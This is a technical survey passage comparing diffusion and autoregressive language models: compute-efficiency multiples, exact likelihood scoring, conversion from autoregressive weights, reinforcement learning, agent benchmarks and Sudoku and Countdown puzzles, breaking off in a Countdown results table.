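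The curves are so flat that lowering the loss by 1% takes about 17% more compute, and a 17% difference in loss becomes a compute multiple of almost 13. Small changes in scoring or in how researchers read the curves can therefore change the multiple a lot. The 2024 study extended its diffusion curve well beyond the largest budget it had tested, until it reached the autoregressive loss. Wang and colleagues stayed within the range of their autoregressive models. The 2024 study's method would have given them a multiple of 10.5 instead of 12.8.

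In *Scaling Behavior of Discrete Diffusion Language Models*, von Rütte, Fluri and colleagues (2025) criticized two other assumptions behind the 16-fold figure. The 2024 study used one learning rate and one batch size (the amount of text in each training step) for every model, although the best values change with the length of training. Its power law also implies that unlimited compute would make text perfectly predictable. Wang and colleagues kept both assumptions so they could compare their results with the older ones. When they trained a few models at three times their largest budget, the losses were about 1% higher than predicted, but the gap between diffusion and autoregressive models was almost exactly as predicted.

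### Four models trained on the same two trillion tokens

*Scaling Beyond Masked Diffusion Language Models* compares the compute needed by three kinds of diffusion model with that needed by next-token prediction. Masked diffusion needed about 14 times as much. Duo, a uniform-state diffusion model, needed about 23 times as much, and Eso-LM, the model with causal attention from *Esoteric Language Models*, needed about 32 times as much.

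The multiple for masked diffusion was 16 when the researchers trained with the factor $1/t$ in the loss and 14 when they dropped it, a reduction of about 12%. The paper's introduction puts the multiple "within about 12%" of autoregressive training, which would make it about 1.12. That must be a mistake, because it contradicts the paper's own results.

The researchers then trained one model of each kind with 1.7 billion parameters on 2.1 trillion tokens of general text and high-quality mathematics. They tested these models on six multiple-choice benchmarks without further training. For GSM8K, they first fine-tuned each model on the GSM8K training set, which had been enlarged to 385,000 problems with help from GPT-4. All four models wrote their answers one token at a time from left to right, so the decoding order and the number of passes per token were also equal.

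The table shows scores on GSM8K and three of the multiple-choice tests. ARC-Easy tests school science, PIQA tests everyday physical common sense, and RACE tests reading comprehension.

| | Compute multiple | ARC-Easy | PIQA | RACE | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive | 1 | 72.7 | 78.1 | 36.2 | 62.9 |
| Masked diffusion | 14 | 50.5 | 62.2 | 34.7 | 58.8 |
| Uniform-state diffusion (Duo) | 23 | 53.4 | 62.7 | 35.0 | 65.8 |
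| Eso-LM | 32 | 46.0 | 55.6 | 26.1 | 33.4 |
| Guessing | | 24.7 | 51.6 | 24.2 | |

The autoregressive model is ahead on all six multiple-choice tests and leads masked diffusion by 22 points on ARC-Easy. On GSM8K, the only test here that needs several steps of calculation, it is 4 points ahead of masked diffusion and 3 points behind Duo.

These GSM8K differences are small for a test with 1,319 questions, on which two equally good models could easily score 3 points apart by chance. The paper's appendix also lists the scores after fine-tuning with different learning rates, each of which falls from a higher value to a lower one during the run.

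| Learning rate | Autoregressive | Masked diffusion | Duo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 to 0.000002 | 62.9 | 58.4 | 64.6 |
| 0.00002 to 0.00000005 | 59.0 | 56.6 | 66.0 |
| 0.00002 to 0.0000005 | 61.6 | 58.8 | 65.8 |
| 0.00002 to 0.000002 | 59.1 | 61.7 | 65.0 |
| 0.00004 to 0.000002 | 55.0 | 57.9 | 62.9 |
| 0.00005 to 0.000005 | 50.7 | 55.3 | 60.5 |

Duo beats the autoregressive model in every row, so its lead does not depend on one setting. But the autoregressive model did best at the lowest starting rate, so it might have improved with an even lower one. Masked diffusion reached 61.7% in one setting, although the main results give 58.8%. With the higher figure, it is practically level with the autoregressive model, and each leads in three of the six rows. All these scores come from one pretraining run per model, and another run might have changed the order.

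The biggest difference in the experiment is between two models that both learn by masked diffusion: an ordinary masked diffusion model and Eso-LM, which uses causal attention over tokens in shuffled order. The researchers fine-tuned Eso-LM with only the setting in the fourth row, where it scored 33.4%, compared with 61.7% for ordinary masked diffusion and 59.1% for the autoregressive model. Changing the attention lowered the score by 28 points, while changing from next-token prediction to ordinary masked diffusion raised it by less than 3.

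### Why loss and arithmetic rank the models differently

Uniform-state diffusion has the best GSM8K score, despite a worse loss than both next-token prediction and masked diffusion. This is partly because the losses are not directly comparable, since next-token prediction's is an exact likelihood and the two diffusion losses are different bounds. A masked diffusion model's bound also gets worse if the model is bad at guessing the start of a text from its end, but this weakness does no harm when the model writes from left to right.

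Fine-tuning probably affects GSM8K scores more than pretraining does. The 2024 study's masked diffusion model had about 1 billion parameters and was pretrained on an older text collection, yet it scored 58.5% after fine-tuning on the same problems, compared with 58.8% for the newer 1.7-billion-parameter model. If better pretraining adds so little, the scores mainly show how well each model learns from the 385,000 fine-tuning examples, and are weaker evidence of what it learned from two trillion tokens of other text.

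Diffusion may have an advantage in this kind of fine-tuning. The models went through the examples five times. An autoregressive model is trained on the same predictions each time, but a diffusion model sees each solution with different tokens masked or replaced, which makes the solutions harder to memorise. Between the gentlest and the most aggressive settings in the table, the autoregressive model lost 12 points, while masked diffusion lost 3 and Duo lost 4. The larger drop is consistent with the autoregressive model overfitting more easily, though the experiment does not test this explanation.

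Von Rütte and colleagues noticed a similar pattern when they compared masked and uniform-state diffusion models with 3 billion parameters. The uniform-state model did slightly better on tests that rely on reasoning, and the masked model did slightly better on tests that rely on knowledge. But the evidence is very weak. On GSM8K, the uniform-state model answered 27 of 1,319 questions correctly (2.05%) and the masked model answered 22 (1.67%). Neither model had been fine-tuned or trained on dedicated mathematical text. The two models tied on ARC-Challenge, a harder version of ARC-Easy. The team trained no autoregressive model on the same data, so these scores can't be used to compare either kind of diffusion with next-token prediction.

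Their results on loss are more informative. They adjusted the batch size and learning rate for each kind of noise, in 510 runs, and found that uniform-state diffusion does best with somewhat larger batches than masked diffusion. The difference in loss between the two shrank from 3.2% at $10^{18}$ FLOPs to 1.7% at $10^{21}$. If that trend continued, the difference would disappear at a few times $10^{24}$ FLOPs. *Scaling Beyond Masked Diffusion Language Models* used one batch size for everything, so its multiple of 23 for Duo may be partly due to unsuitable settings.

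### Scoring a diffusion model exactly

The likelihood bound averages over random orders, but diffusion models in use normally choose their order by a fixed rule, such as confidence. Turok, Schiff and colleagues (2026), in *DUEL*, use this to compute the likelihood exactly. With a fixed rule, the tokens already visible determine which position comes next, so only one order can produce a given text. The procedure replays that order:

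1. Mask the whole text and let the model predict every position.
2. Use the rule to choose the next position.
3. Note the probability that the model gave to the true token there, and reveal that token.
4. Repeat until the whole text is visible, then add up the logarithms of the probabilities.

If $\sigma_i$ is the position that the rule chooses at step $i$, the result is

$$\log p(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{L} \log p_\theta(x_{\sigma_i} \mid x_{\sigma_1}, \dots, x_{\sigma_{i-1}}).$$

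Suppose a text has two tokens, and the model gives it a probability of 40% when it fills in the left token first and 4% when it fills in the right token first. A model that chose the order at random would produce the text with a probability of 22%. The likelihood bound averages the logarithms instead, which gives about 13%. If the model's rule is to start on the left, the true probability is 40%. The rule could also pick the worse order, but confident predictions are usually better, so on average the exact loss is lower than the bound.

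Scoring texts one token at a time takes a lot of compute. Wang and colleagues used about 2,400 GPU hours to train their ordinary masked diffusion models and about 8,400 to score them. The method also does not work for models that revise tokens they have written, such as Duo, so it cannot measure how much of Duo's 23-fold gap comes from the bound.

Turok and colleagues applied the method to the original models from the 2024 study. Using the bound, they got a compute multiple of 15.9 at $10^{20}$ FLOPs, close to the published figure. The multiple fell to 9.4 when they scored the same models exactly, from left to right, so more than a third of the gap came from the scoring method.

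The bound can also lower scores on multiple-choice tests, where the model's answer is the option with the highest likelihood. Suppose the correct option has a log-likelihood of −20 and a wrong one has −21. If the bound is 3 too low for the correct option and 1 too low for the wrong one, the scores become −23 and −22, and the model gets the question wrong. Turok and colleagues tested LLaDA with all three ways of scoring.

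| | Bound | Exact, by confidence | Exact, left to right |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSAT, reading comprehension | 55.4 | 60.2 | 65.1 |
| LSAT, logical reasoning | 41.0 | 42.5 | 45.0 |
| LogiQA (logical reasoning) | 34.1 | 39.0 | 41.6 |
| MuTual (reasoning about dialogues) | 50.1 | 51.6 | 51.7 |
| PIQA | 74.8 | 76.1 | 76.7 |
| HellaSwag | 70.7 | 71.4 | 71.1 |
| Average | 54.3 | 56.8 | 58.5 |

Every column uses the same LLaDA weights. The largest gains are on the LSAT and LogiQA, so studies that use the bound can make diffusion models look worse at reasoning than they are. Left-to-right scoring gives the best result on five of the six tests, even though LLaDA was trained on every order equally.

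However, this does not explain the 22-point gap on ARC-Easy. Turok and colleagues chose tests whose answer options average about 18 tokens or more, because token order causes little error in the bound when answers are short. The options in ARC-Easy are often only a few words. When Wang and colleagues switched their ordinary masked diffusion models to exact scoring, average accuracy on eight mostly similar tests, including ARC-Easy, rose by only 0.4 points.

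Masked diffusion models predicted text worse than autoregressive models even when scored by exact likelihood. Turok and colleagues compared small models with the same number of parameters, training data and training compute. On web text, the autoregressive model had a perplexity of 17.5 (lower is better), while masked diffusion had 23.0 by the bound and 21.9 by the exact likelihood. On Wikipedia articles, LLaDA had an exact perplexity of 14.5, against 7.9 for LLaMA3. LLaDA still scored higher on GSM8K. The two were trained on different data, but a model can evidently be much worse at predicting ordinary text and still be better at arithmetic.

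### Smaller blocks and a smaller gap

Wang and colleagues remeasured the compute multiple under current practice. They trained about 1,700 models with up to 2.1 billion parameters, using exact likelihoods and the block sizes of recent diffusion models. Some models were single networks, and others had separate parts for reading the finished text and filling in the current block. The table gives the multiples at $10^{20}$ FLOPs and the average accuracy on eight tests of common sense, science knowledge, reading and word prediction.

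| | Multiple by the bound | Multiple by exact likelihood | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary masked diffusion | 17.8 | 12.8 | 40.9% |
| One network, blocks of 32 | 16.5 | 9.6 | 41.3% |
| One network, blocks of 16 | 13.6 | 7.8 | 41.6% |
| One network, blocks of 8 | 10.1 | 5.9 | 41.8% |
| One network, blocks of 4 | 6.3 | 4.1 | 41.8% |
| Two parts, blocks of 32 | 12.0 | 7.8 | 41.5% |
| Two parts, blocks of 16 | 9.8 | 6.3 | 41.3% |
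| Two parts, blocks of 8 | 7.1 | 4.6 | 42.6% |
| Two parts, blocks of 4 | 4.2 | 3.0 | 42.3% |
| Autoregressive | 1 | 1 | 44.5% |

The paper's headline figures of 7.8, 4.6 and 3.0 are for the models with two parts. They show that training a diffusion model from scratch can take much less compute than the 16-fold figure suggested. But the multiple falls mostly because the models become more like autoregressive ones. With blocks of four, the model only has to handle different orders for four tokens at a time. Wang and colleagues take the result as evidence that some left-to-right bias helps a model learn language.

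Some of the remaining gap is unrelated to prediction order, because the single-network version processes both a clean copy and a masked copy of every text, which roughly doubles the compute per training step. Even with one-token blocks, when it would be learning next-token prediction, it would need about twice the compute of an ordinary autoregressive model. This doubling could account for about half of the multiple of 4.1 for four-token blocks.

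Wang and colleagues conclude that improvements in likelihood carry over to test scores, because models with lower losses also tend to have higher average accuracy. This is roughly true of models that share the same budget, but not of models with similar losses and different objectives. With $10^{19}$ FLOPs, the best autoregressive model had a loss of 2.74 and an average accuracy of 37.6%. Masked diffusion with ten times the compute had a slightly worse loss, 2.78, but an accuracy of 40.9%. The autoregressive models reached 40.5% with $3 \times 10^{19}$ FLOPs, so masked diffusion needs roughly 3 times as much compute to match their accuracy, compared with 12.8 times as much to match their loss.

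The threefold gap is a rough estimate, because each model comes from a single random seed and the autoregressive average jumps by 2.7 points between the two largest budgets. But the smaller budgets give similar results, and the estimate fits the results for the 1.7-billion-parameter models, where a large difference in loss went with a small difference on GSM8K. A compute multiple measures how efficiently a model learns to predict text, and is a poor guide to how much worse one kind of model will be at a particular task. None of the eight tests requires a long chain of reasoning, and models this small would probably solve almost no MATH problems.

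### When the text runs out

In these pretraining comparisons, text was plentiful and compute was the limit. Wang and colleagues cite two studies of what happens when text runs out and models have to train on the same text repeatedly, *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* by Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues (2025) and *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* by Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025). Both found that autoregressive models are ahead at first, but masked diffusion models overtake them after enough passes over the text.

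Earlier work had found that an autoregressive model can be trained on the same text about four times before repetition becomes clearly less useful than new text. Prabhudesai and colleagues estimated that masked diffusion models can repeat it about 100 times. Ni, Liu and colleagues trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 10 billion tokens of Python code for about 150 passes, or about 1.5 trillion tokens in total. The diffusion model was better at programming than an autoregressive model with matched settings. They also trained a 1-billion-parameter diffusion model on only 1 billion tokens, repeated many times. It scored over 56% on HellaSwag and over 33% on MMLU. Guessing would give 25% on both, so the MMLU score is still low.

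The usual explanation is that masking works as data augmentation, which means making altered copies of the training examples. With next-token prediction, the model gets the same 2,048 prediction tasks every time it passes through a text of 2,048 tokens. With masked diffusion, each pass uses a new masking pattern drawn from $2^{2048}$ possible ones, so even the hundredth pass contains predictions that the model has never made. These extra tasks stop the model from simply memorising the text when text is scarce, but when there is enough new text, they take compute away from the predictions the model needs most.

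If this is right, autoregressive models should be able to gain the same advantage. *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* gives some support, since adding reversed text to next-token training helped when data was the limit. Ni, Liu and colleagues improved autoregressive models by adding noise to their input or parameters, but the models still did not match diffusion. Neither experiment gave an autoregressive model nearly as much variety in its training tasks as masked diffusion has, so it remains unclear how much of the advantage such a model could gain while still predicting the next token.

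Repeating training data could matter for reasoning in particular, because good worked solutions are much scarcer than ordinary text. But diffusion models benefit from repetition only up to a point. *Scaling Beyond Masked Diffusion Language Models* reports that fine-tuning on its 385,000 problems for 20 passes instead of 5 made both masked diffusion and Duo worse on GSM8K at every learning rate. At the setting used for the main results, masked diffusion fell from 58.8% to 54.9% and Duo from 65.8% to 59.8%. The paper did not test the longer fine-tuning on the autoregressive model, which might have lost even more.

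## Whether strong diffusion models inherited their reasoning from autoregressive ones

Many diffusion language models were made by taking a trained autoregressive model and continuing to train it with a diffusion loss, which takes far less compute than training from scratch. A converted model may be good at mathematics, but its scores can't show that diffusion training produces reasoning, because the model may have already learned to reason from next-token prediction.

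According to Bertolani, Bucciarelli and colleagues' *Diffusion Language Models* (2026), Dream, SDLM and Fast-dLLM started from autoregressive weights, LLaDA was trained from scratch, and LLaDA 1.5 started from the weights of another diffusion model. *Dream 7B* (2025) reports that Dream's diffusion stage used 580 billion tokens, while Qwen2.5, the source of its weights, had already been trained on 18 trillion. Diffusion training accounted for only about 3% of the combined total.

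LLaDA and iLLaDA learned multi-step arithmetic from scratch, so a diffusion model doesn't need to be converted from an autoregressive one to reason at that level. It is harder to tell whether the strongest diffusion models, which score far above iLLaDA on competition mathematics, inherited their reasoning from autoregressive models.

### How conversion works

Bie, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLaDA2.0*, converted two autoregressive models from Ant Group, Ling-mini-2.0 with 16 billion parameters and Ling-flash-2.0 with 100 billion. Because next-token prediction is block diffusion with one-token blocks, they could change the objective gradually:

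1. They increased the block length from 1 token to 4, 32, 64 and finally 4,096, so that each training text was a single block.
2. They trained the model on a large amount of text with ordinary masked diffusion.
3. They reduced the block length again in steps, to about 32 tokens, so that the model could write faster and reuse stored computations.

Bie and colleagues warn that switching objectives abruptly often makes training unstable and destroys much of the model's knowledge. Even with the gradual method, gradients could explode because the mask token had never appeared in Ling's training and its embedding had shrunk to almost zero. To prevent this, the team added random noise to the embedding at the start of the conversion.

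Other teams have used different methods. Dream's developers moved gradually from causal to bidirectional attention. RND1, another converted model, was switched at once, but its developers found they had to limit how much some layers changed to keep the model from forgetting facts. All these methods are meant to preserve the original model's abilities, so similar scores before and after conversion are the intended result.

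Google DeepMind built DiffusionGemma by converting the final public version of Gemma 4 26B, which had already learned to write a long chain of thought before answering (*DiffusionGemma Technical Report*, 2026). The conversion used less than 10% as many tokens as Gemma 4's own training.

In the first stage of the conversion, the team trained the network as a uniform-state diffusion model that generates text in blocks of 256 tokens. Short answers became good after moderate training, but chains of thought needed much more and at first often broke down into stuttering or loops. The ability to reason at length therefore did not transfer immediately. A second stage combined reinforcement learning with training to generate text in fewer steps.

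To write a block, the finished model starts with 256 random tokens. In each pass it predicts all of them, keeps the predictions with the highest confidence and replaces the rest with new random tokens. A block takes about 12 passes on average, which works out to roughly 20 tokens per pass.

### Converted models and their parents

The next table compares the two LLaDA2.0 models with the Ling models they came from. AIME is an American mathematics competition for high-school students and is harder than most of MATH. ZebraLogic is a set of logic puzzles that involve matching people to houses, pets and so on from a list of clues.

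| | Ling-mini-2.0 | LLaDA2.0-mini | Ling-flash-2.0 | LLaDA2.0-flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 94.6 | 94.2 | 95.5 | 96.1 |
| MATH | 94.7 | 93.2 | 96.1 | 95.4 |
| BBH | 83.7 | 78.2 | 89.4 | 86.8 |
| AIME 2025 | 47.7 | 36.7 | 55.9 | 60.0 |
| ZebraLogic | 79.9 | 64.2 | 87.6 | 82.3 |
| Average of all tests | 65.8 | 64.3 | 72.2 | 73.2 |

The smaller model lost almost nothing on GSM8K, but 11 points on AIME and nearly 16 on ZebraLogic. The larger model lost 5 points on ZebraLogic and gained 4 on AIME. AIME has only 30 problems, so that gain is about one more correct answer.

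Bie and colleagues suggest that diffusion may have an inherent advantage in structured tasks such as programming, where LLaDA2.0-flash scored 94.5 on HumanEval, compared with 86.0 for Ling-flash-2.0. But the LLaDA2.0 models had their own fine-tuning, which could explain the difference. A better control would be a Ling model that continued next-token training on the same text and then had the same fine-tuning.

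Inherited weights do not guarantee these results either. A preview version of LLaDA2.0-flash scored only 39.9 on ZebraLogic and 23.3 on AIME, so the results depend heavily on how developers convert the model and train it afterward.

DiffusionGemma allows a more revealing comparison because the same weights can still generate text from left to right, one token at a time. The table shows its scores in both modes with thinking on. GPQA Diamond contains graduate-level science questions, LiveCodeBench contains programming problems, and HiddenMath is an unpublished Google test.

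| | DiffusionGemma, diffusion | DiffusionGemma, left to right | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 96.3 | 96.6 | 96.7 |
| AIME 2026 | 69.1 | 84.2 | 88.3 |
| GPQA Diamond | 73.2 | 79.8 | 82.3 |
| BIG-Bench Extra Hard | 47.6 | 59.1 | 64.8 |
| HiddenMath | 80.6 | 85.4 | 87.2 |
| LiveCodeBench | 69.1 | 71.4 | 77.1 |
| Average length in tokens | 4,001 | 5,184 | 7,207 |

All three score about the same on GSM8K, which is too easy to distinguish them. On AIME, conversion lowered the score by 19 points, and writing from left to right recovered 15 of them. It also recovered at least two thirds of the loss on GPQA Diamond, BIG-Bench Extra Hard and HiddenMath, but less than a third on LiveCodeBench. DiffusionGemma's weights therefore retain most of Gemma 4's reasoning ability, but the diffusion mode uses only part of it.

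This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of left-to-right order, because in diffusion mode the model also writes about 20 tokens per pass instead of one, which the second training stage prepared it to do in few steps, and it writes shorter chains of thought. With thinking switched off, writing from left to right recovers much less of the gap to Gemma 4. DiffusionGemma scores 50.8 on AIME in diffusion mode and 57.5 from left to right, while Gemma 4 scores 80.0. The conversion evidently changed more than the way the model writes, perhaps because the second stage taught it to be brief.

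The comparison between Dream and Qwen2.5 is much rougher. In tests by Li, Muhtar and colleagues, Dream's best scores were 68.9% on GSM8K and 35.0% on MATH-500. The iLLaDA paper reports much higher scores for the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 7B, 91.6% on GSM8K and 75.5% on the full MATH test. But the two models were tested and fine-tuned differently. Dream's developers used 1.8 million examples from two open projects, Tulu 3 and SmolLM 2, while Alibaba used its own data and reinforcement learning for Qwen2.5. Most of the gap could therefore come from what happened after pretraining rather than from the conversion.

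### Mercury

The start-up Inception sells diffusion models called Mercury. When it launched Mercury 2 in February 2026, it claimed scores of 91 on AIME, 74 on GPQA Diamond and 67 on LiveCodeBench, according to The Decoder's *Inception launches Mercury 2, the first diffusion-based language reasoning model*. In the same comparison, Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Haiku scored 84, 67 and 62 with reasoning switched on. Google's Gemini 3 Flash scored lower than both on AIME, with 78, but much higher on the other two tests, with 90 and 91.

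Google DeepMind later tested Mercury 2 through its public interface. At high reasoning effort, it scored 91.7 on AIME 2026, 75.2 on GPQA Diamond and 79.4 on LiveCodeBench, which supports Inception's claims. But some of Google's results for rival models may be unreliable. In the same table, LLaDA2.1-flash, a successor to LLaDA2.0-flash, scores 80.0 on AIME but 45.0 on the far easier GSM8K, which suggests a formatting or scoring problem.

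Mercury 3 followed in October 2026. Inception's *Diffusion at Scale* claims that the model beats OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 across a range of benchmarks while writing more than 1,000 tokens per second. Inception also reports that Mercury 3 is over 40 times as large as Mercury 1, and concludes that the scaling laws behind autoregressive models hold for diffusion too. TinyFish AI, a customer quoted in the announcement, says its web agent completed half of 50 live tasks with Mercury 3.

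Neither the Mercury 3 announcement nor The Decoder's article on Mercury 2 states whether Inception started from autoregressive weights. Google DeepMind describes starting from such weights as common practice for diffusion models. The Mercury models show that a diffusion model can reason well, but until Inception discloses how it trained them, it is unclear whether they learned to do so through diffusion alone.

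### Borrowed data and borrowed plans

Autoregressive models also influence diffusion models trained from scratch. Nie and colleagues used small autoregressive models to choose the mix of LLaDA's training data. Part of the fine-tuning data for iLLaDA and the 1.7-billion-parameter diffusion models came from other language models, including GPT-4.

This influence matters less than inherited weights. A diffusion model still has to learn from the solutions through its own loss, and many autoregressive models learn from solutions written by other models too. But it is hard to know how well a diffusion model would reason if it had learned only from text written by people.

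An autoregressive model can also help while the diffusion model is answering. In *Think First, Diffuse Fast*, St Sauver (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write a plan of about 100 tokens for each problem, without giving it the correct answer, and put the plan in LLaDA's prompt. St Sauver also gave the plans to LLaMA 3.1 8B, an autoregressive model similar in size to LLaDA.

| | LLaDA | LLaDA with plan | LLaMA | LLaMA with plan |
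|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 75.6 | 87.2 | 82.0 | 87.7 |
| MATH-500 | 35.8 | 41.8 | 43.0 | 49.6 |
| HumanEval | 37.2 | 50.0 | 45.7 | 47.0 |
| Countdown | 19.1 | 31.2 | 19.1 | 31.2 |

St Sauver proposes that a diffusion model has to coordinate all parts of its answer at once, and that a plan gives those parts something fixed to work from. This would account for LLaDA's larger gains on GSM8K and HumanEval, but not for the equal gains on Countdown or the slightly smaller gain on MATH-500. LLaDA also had more room to improve on GSM8K. To test whether this explained its larger gain there, St Sauver compressed LLaMA until its score fell to 73.2%. The plans then raised LLaMA's score to 80.3%, a gain of 7 points that is still smaller than LLaDA's 12, although compression also made some of LLaMA's answers repeat themselves.

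A set of altered plans helps to show what LLaDA used:

| Text added to the prompt | LLaDA on GSM8K |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.6 |
| Random tokens | 78.2 |
| The plan with its words shuffled | 80.0 |
| A plan for another problem | 71.0 |
| A plausible but wrong strategy | 59.3 |
| The right strategy with wrong numbers | 74.5 |
| The full plan | 86.9 |

The wrong strategy lowered LLaDA's score by 16 points, so LLaDA clearly follows the plan. The numbers in the plan matter too, because changing them removed the full plan's entire gain of 11 points. LLaDA either needs the correct numbers or loses as much from the wrong ones as it gains from the strategy. St Sauver concludes that the numbers hardly matter because LLaDA scores about the same with wrong numbers as with no plan, but the right comparison is with the full plan.

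For 212 of the 1,319 problems, the correct answer appeared in the plan but not in the question. LLaDA did better on these problems, but they account for only a small part of the overall gain.

LLaDA's score depended heavily on the quality of the planner. Plans by LLaMA 3.1 8B lowered the score to 74.0%, and LLaDA's own plans left it at 74.9%. The experiment shows that LLaDA benefits when a much stronger model makes the main decisions, but not that the planner has to be autoregressive, since St Sauver did not test a strong diffusion model as the planner.

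### Reinforcement learning

The main obstacle to reinforcement learning for diffusion models is estimating the probability of the model's own answer. They normally have to estimate it because they could have written the answer in many different orders. Doing this with random maskings is slow. LLaDA's evaluation method uses 128 of them, far too many to repeat at every training step.

Zhao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *d1*, use a cheap approximation. They mask the whole answer $o$, run the network once and add up the log-probabilities of the tokens:

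$$\log p(o \mid q) \approx \sum_{k=1}^{|o|} \log p_\theta(o_k \mid q', \square, \dots, \square).$$

Here $q'$ is the question with a random share of its tokens masked. This random masking lets the team make more training updates per batch of answers, which saves compute.

The approximation treats the tokens as independent. In the runner's problem, LLaDA might write 72 once 48 and 24 are in place and the total is easy to predict. The approximation instead uses the probability of 72 with all the working hidden, which may be very low. It is therefore least accurate for the tokens that depend most on earlier reasoning.

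The rest of the training follows GRPO. Zhao and colleagues also fine-tuned LLaDA on s1K, 1,000 problems with detailed solutions that include checks and backtracking. The table shows accuracy with answers of 256 tokens. The Sudoku puzzles have a four-by-four grid, and the Countdown problems use three numbers.

| | GSM8K | MATH-500 | Countdown | Sudoku |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA | 76.7 | 32.4 | 19.5 | 6.7 |
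| Fine-tuning only | 78.8 | 32.6 | 14.5 | 8.5 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 79.8 | 37.2 | 31.3 | 12.9 |
| Both (d1) | 81.1 | 38.6 | 32.0 | 16.7 |

Reinforcement learning improved results on every test, and by more than fine-tuning did. LLaDA began without autoregressive weights, so it could benefit without inheriting a network that could already reason. But the researchers trained a separate model for each test, so the gains on Countdown and Sudoku do not show a general improvement in planning. They also reported the best of several checkpoints for the versions with reinforcement learning but only the final checkpoint for fine-tuning alone, which somewhat favours reinforcement learning.

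Later methods try to improve the estimate. SPG, for example, uses a lower and an upper bound on the probability of an answer, and the true probability always lies between them. It raises the lower bound for good answers and lowers the upper bound for bad ones, because lowering only the lower bound would not guarantee that a bad answer became less likely.

*Informed Masking* (2026) adds a rule that uses the structure of the text to choose which tokens to mask. With SPG and this rule, LLaDA reached 45.2% on MATH-500, compared with 41.8% when the choice depended on the model's uncertainty. The best score for d1 at any answer length was 40.2%. *Mask-Aware Policy Gradients for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train the choice of position and the choice of token together, and reports that this improves performance in mathematics and programming.

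Reinforcement learning also improved DiffusionGemma, but in this case it partly restored an ability that the conversion had damaged. The second training stage raised the model's average on GPQA Diamond and LiveCodeBench by about 10 points, to 71. Gemma 4 averages nearly 80 on the same tests, so the first stage had lowered the average by about 19 points and the second recovered roughly half of that loss.

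### Diffusion models as agents

An agent works on a task over many turns, using the result of each action to decide what to do next, so it has to notice when an approach has failed. In *The Bitter Lesson of Diffusion Language Models for Agentic Workflows* (ACL 2026), Lu, Ding and colleagues tested four diffusion models and two autoregressive ones as agents.

Three of the tests take place in simulated worlds, where the agent does household tasks (AlfWorld), runs science experiments (ScienceWorld) or moves around a grid (BabyAI). In the tool tests, the agent must call other programs in an exact format. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed. Qwen3 8B ran with its thinking mode off.

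| | AlfWorld | ScienceWorld | BabyAI | All tool tasks | Tool tasks with several turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 76.1 | 26.7 | 32.1 | 57.8 | 12.5 |
| Ministral 8B | 45.5 | 13.3 | 36.6 | 39.5 | 4.0 |
| LLaDA 8B | 5.2 | 1.1 | 16.1 | 19.4 | 0 |
| Dream 7B | 0.7 | 0.6 | 8.9 | 13.6 | 0 |
| Fast-dLLM v2 7B | 3.3 | 0.7 | 5.4 | 15.0 | 0 |
| dLLM-Var 8B | 0.7 | 0 | 5.4 | 28.0 | 0 |

In the simulated worlds, the diffusion models often repeated the same failed action three or more times in a row. In the tool tests, most of them tended to produce badly formatted calls, while LLaDA more often left out required values. Even after automatic checks and repairs, 86% of the outputs still failed. The diffusion models were more useful in supporting roles, such as summarising what an agent had done or choosing which tools it might need.

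Lu and colleagues blame parallel generation, which they think weakens the links between steps. A decoding rule that delays uncertain choices raised Fast-dLLM v2's score on AlfWorld from 3.3% to 10.4%, but that is still far below the score of either autoregressive model.

Starting from autoregressive weights did not prevent these failures. Dream and Fast-dLLM v2 both started from such weights, and both did worse than LLaDA in BabyAI and on tool tasks overall. The comparison uses Qwen3 rather than the older Qwen2.5, which Dream was built from, so part of the gap between Qwen3 and the diffusion models may reflect Qwen3's better data and additional training on tool use.

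Newer converted models do much better. On a larger version of the tool test, LLaDA2.0-flash scored 75.4 and Ling-flash-2.0 scored 67.6. In Tau2, where an agent serves customers over several turns, DiffusionGemma completed 71.5% of the retail tasks, 69.0% of the airline tasks and 28.1% of the telecom tasks. Diffusion therefore probably doesn't prevent multi-step work of this kind. Gemma 4 scored 7 to 15 points higher in each area, and having DiffusionGemma write from left to right closed less than half of the gap.

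## Puzzles and planning tasks where left-to-right models fall behind

Diffusion models beat autoregressive models by wide margins on some puzzles, though they have done badly as agents. The best-known results come from Sudoku and Countdown. Researchers usually train small models on a single puzzle, so both kinds of model learn from the same examples.

### Why the first cell is a bad place to start

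In this small Sudoku, every row, column and two-by-two box has to contain the digits 1 to 4:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | □ | □ | □ | 4 |
| Row 2 | 3 | □ | □ | □ |
| Row 3 | □ | 3 | □ | 1 |
| Row 4 | □ | □ | 2 | □ |

The first cell has a 4 in its row and a 3 in its column, so it could be 1 or 2. Row 3 is easier. Its two gaps need a 2 and a 4, and column 3 already has a 2, so the gap in column 3 must be 4 and the gap at the start of the row must be 2. Column 1 now has a 2, so the first cell must be 1.

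A model that fills in the easiest cell first needs only one short deduction at a time, while a model that writes the grid from left to right has to make all of them inside the network before it writes its first digit. If it guesses 2 instead, it can complete the first two rows without breaking a rule, and the mistake doesn't show until row 3.

Countdown solutions, by contrast, run from left to right, with each equation using the result of the one before. To reach 14 from 97, 38, 3 and 17, one can write 97 − 38 = 59, then 59 − 17 = 42, then 42 / 3 = 14. But the first choice still depends on the end, as in the star graph, because the only reason to start with 97 − 38 is that 59 leads to 42, which is three times 14.

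### Small models trained on one puzzle

In *Beyond Autoregression*, Ye, Gao and colleagues (2024) generated 500,000 Countdown problems and trained models on them, reserving a tenth of the target numbers for testing. The table shows the percentage of problems solved with three, four and five starting numbers. The autoregressive models trained from scratch use the GPT-2 architecture, while LLaMA had already been pretrained on ordinary text.

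| | Parameters | 3 numbers | 4 numbers | 5 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive, from scratch | 6 million | 94.1 | 31.9 | 4.3 |
| Autoregressive, from scratch | 85 million | 95.9 | 45.8 | 5.1 |
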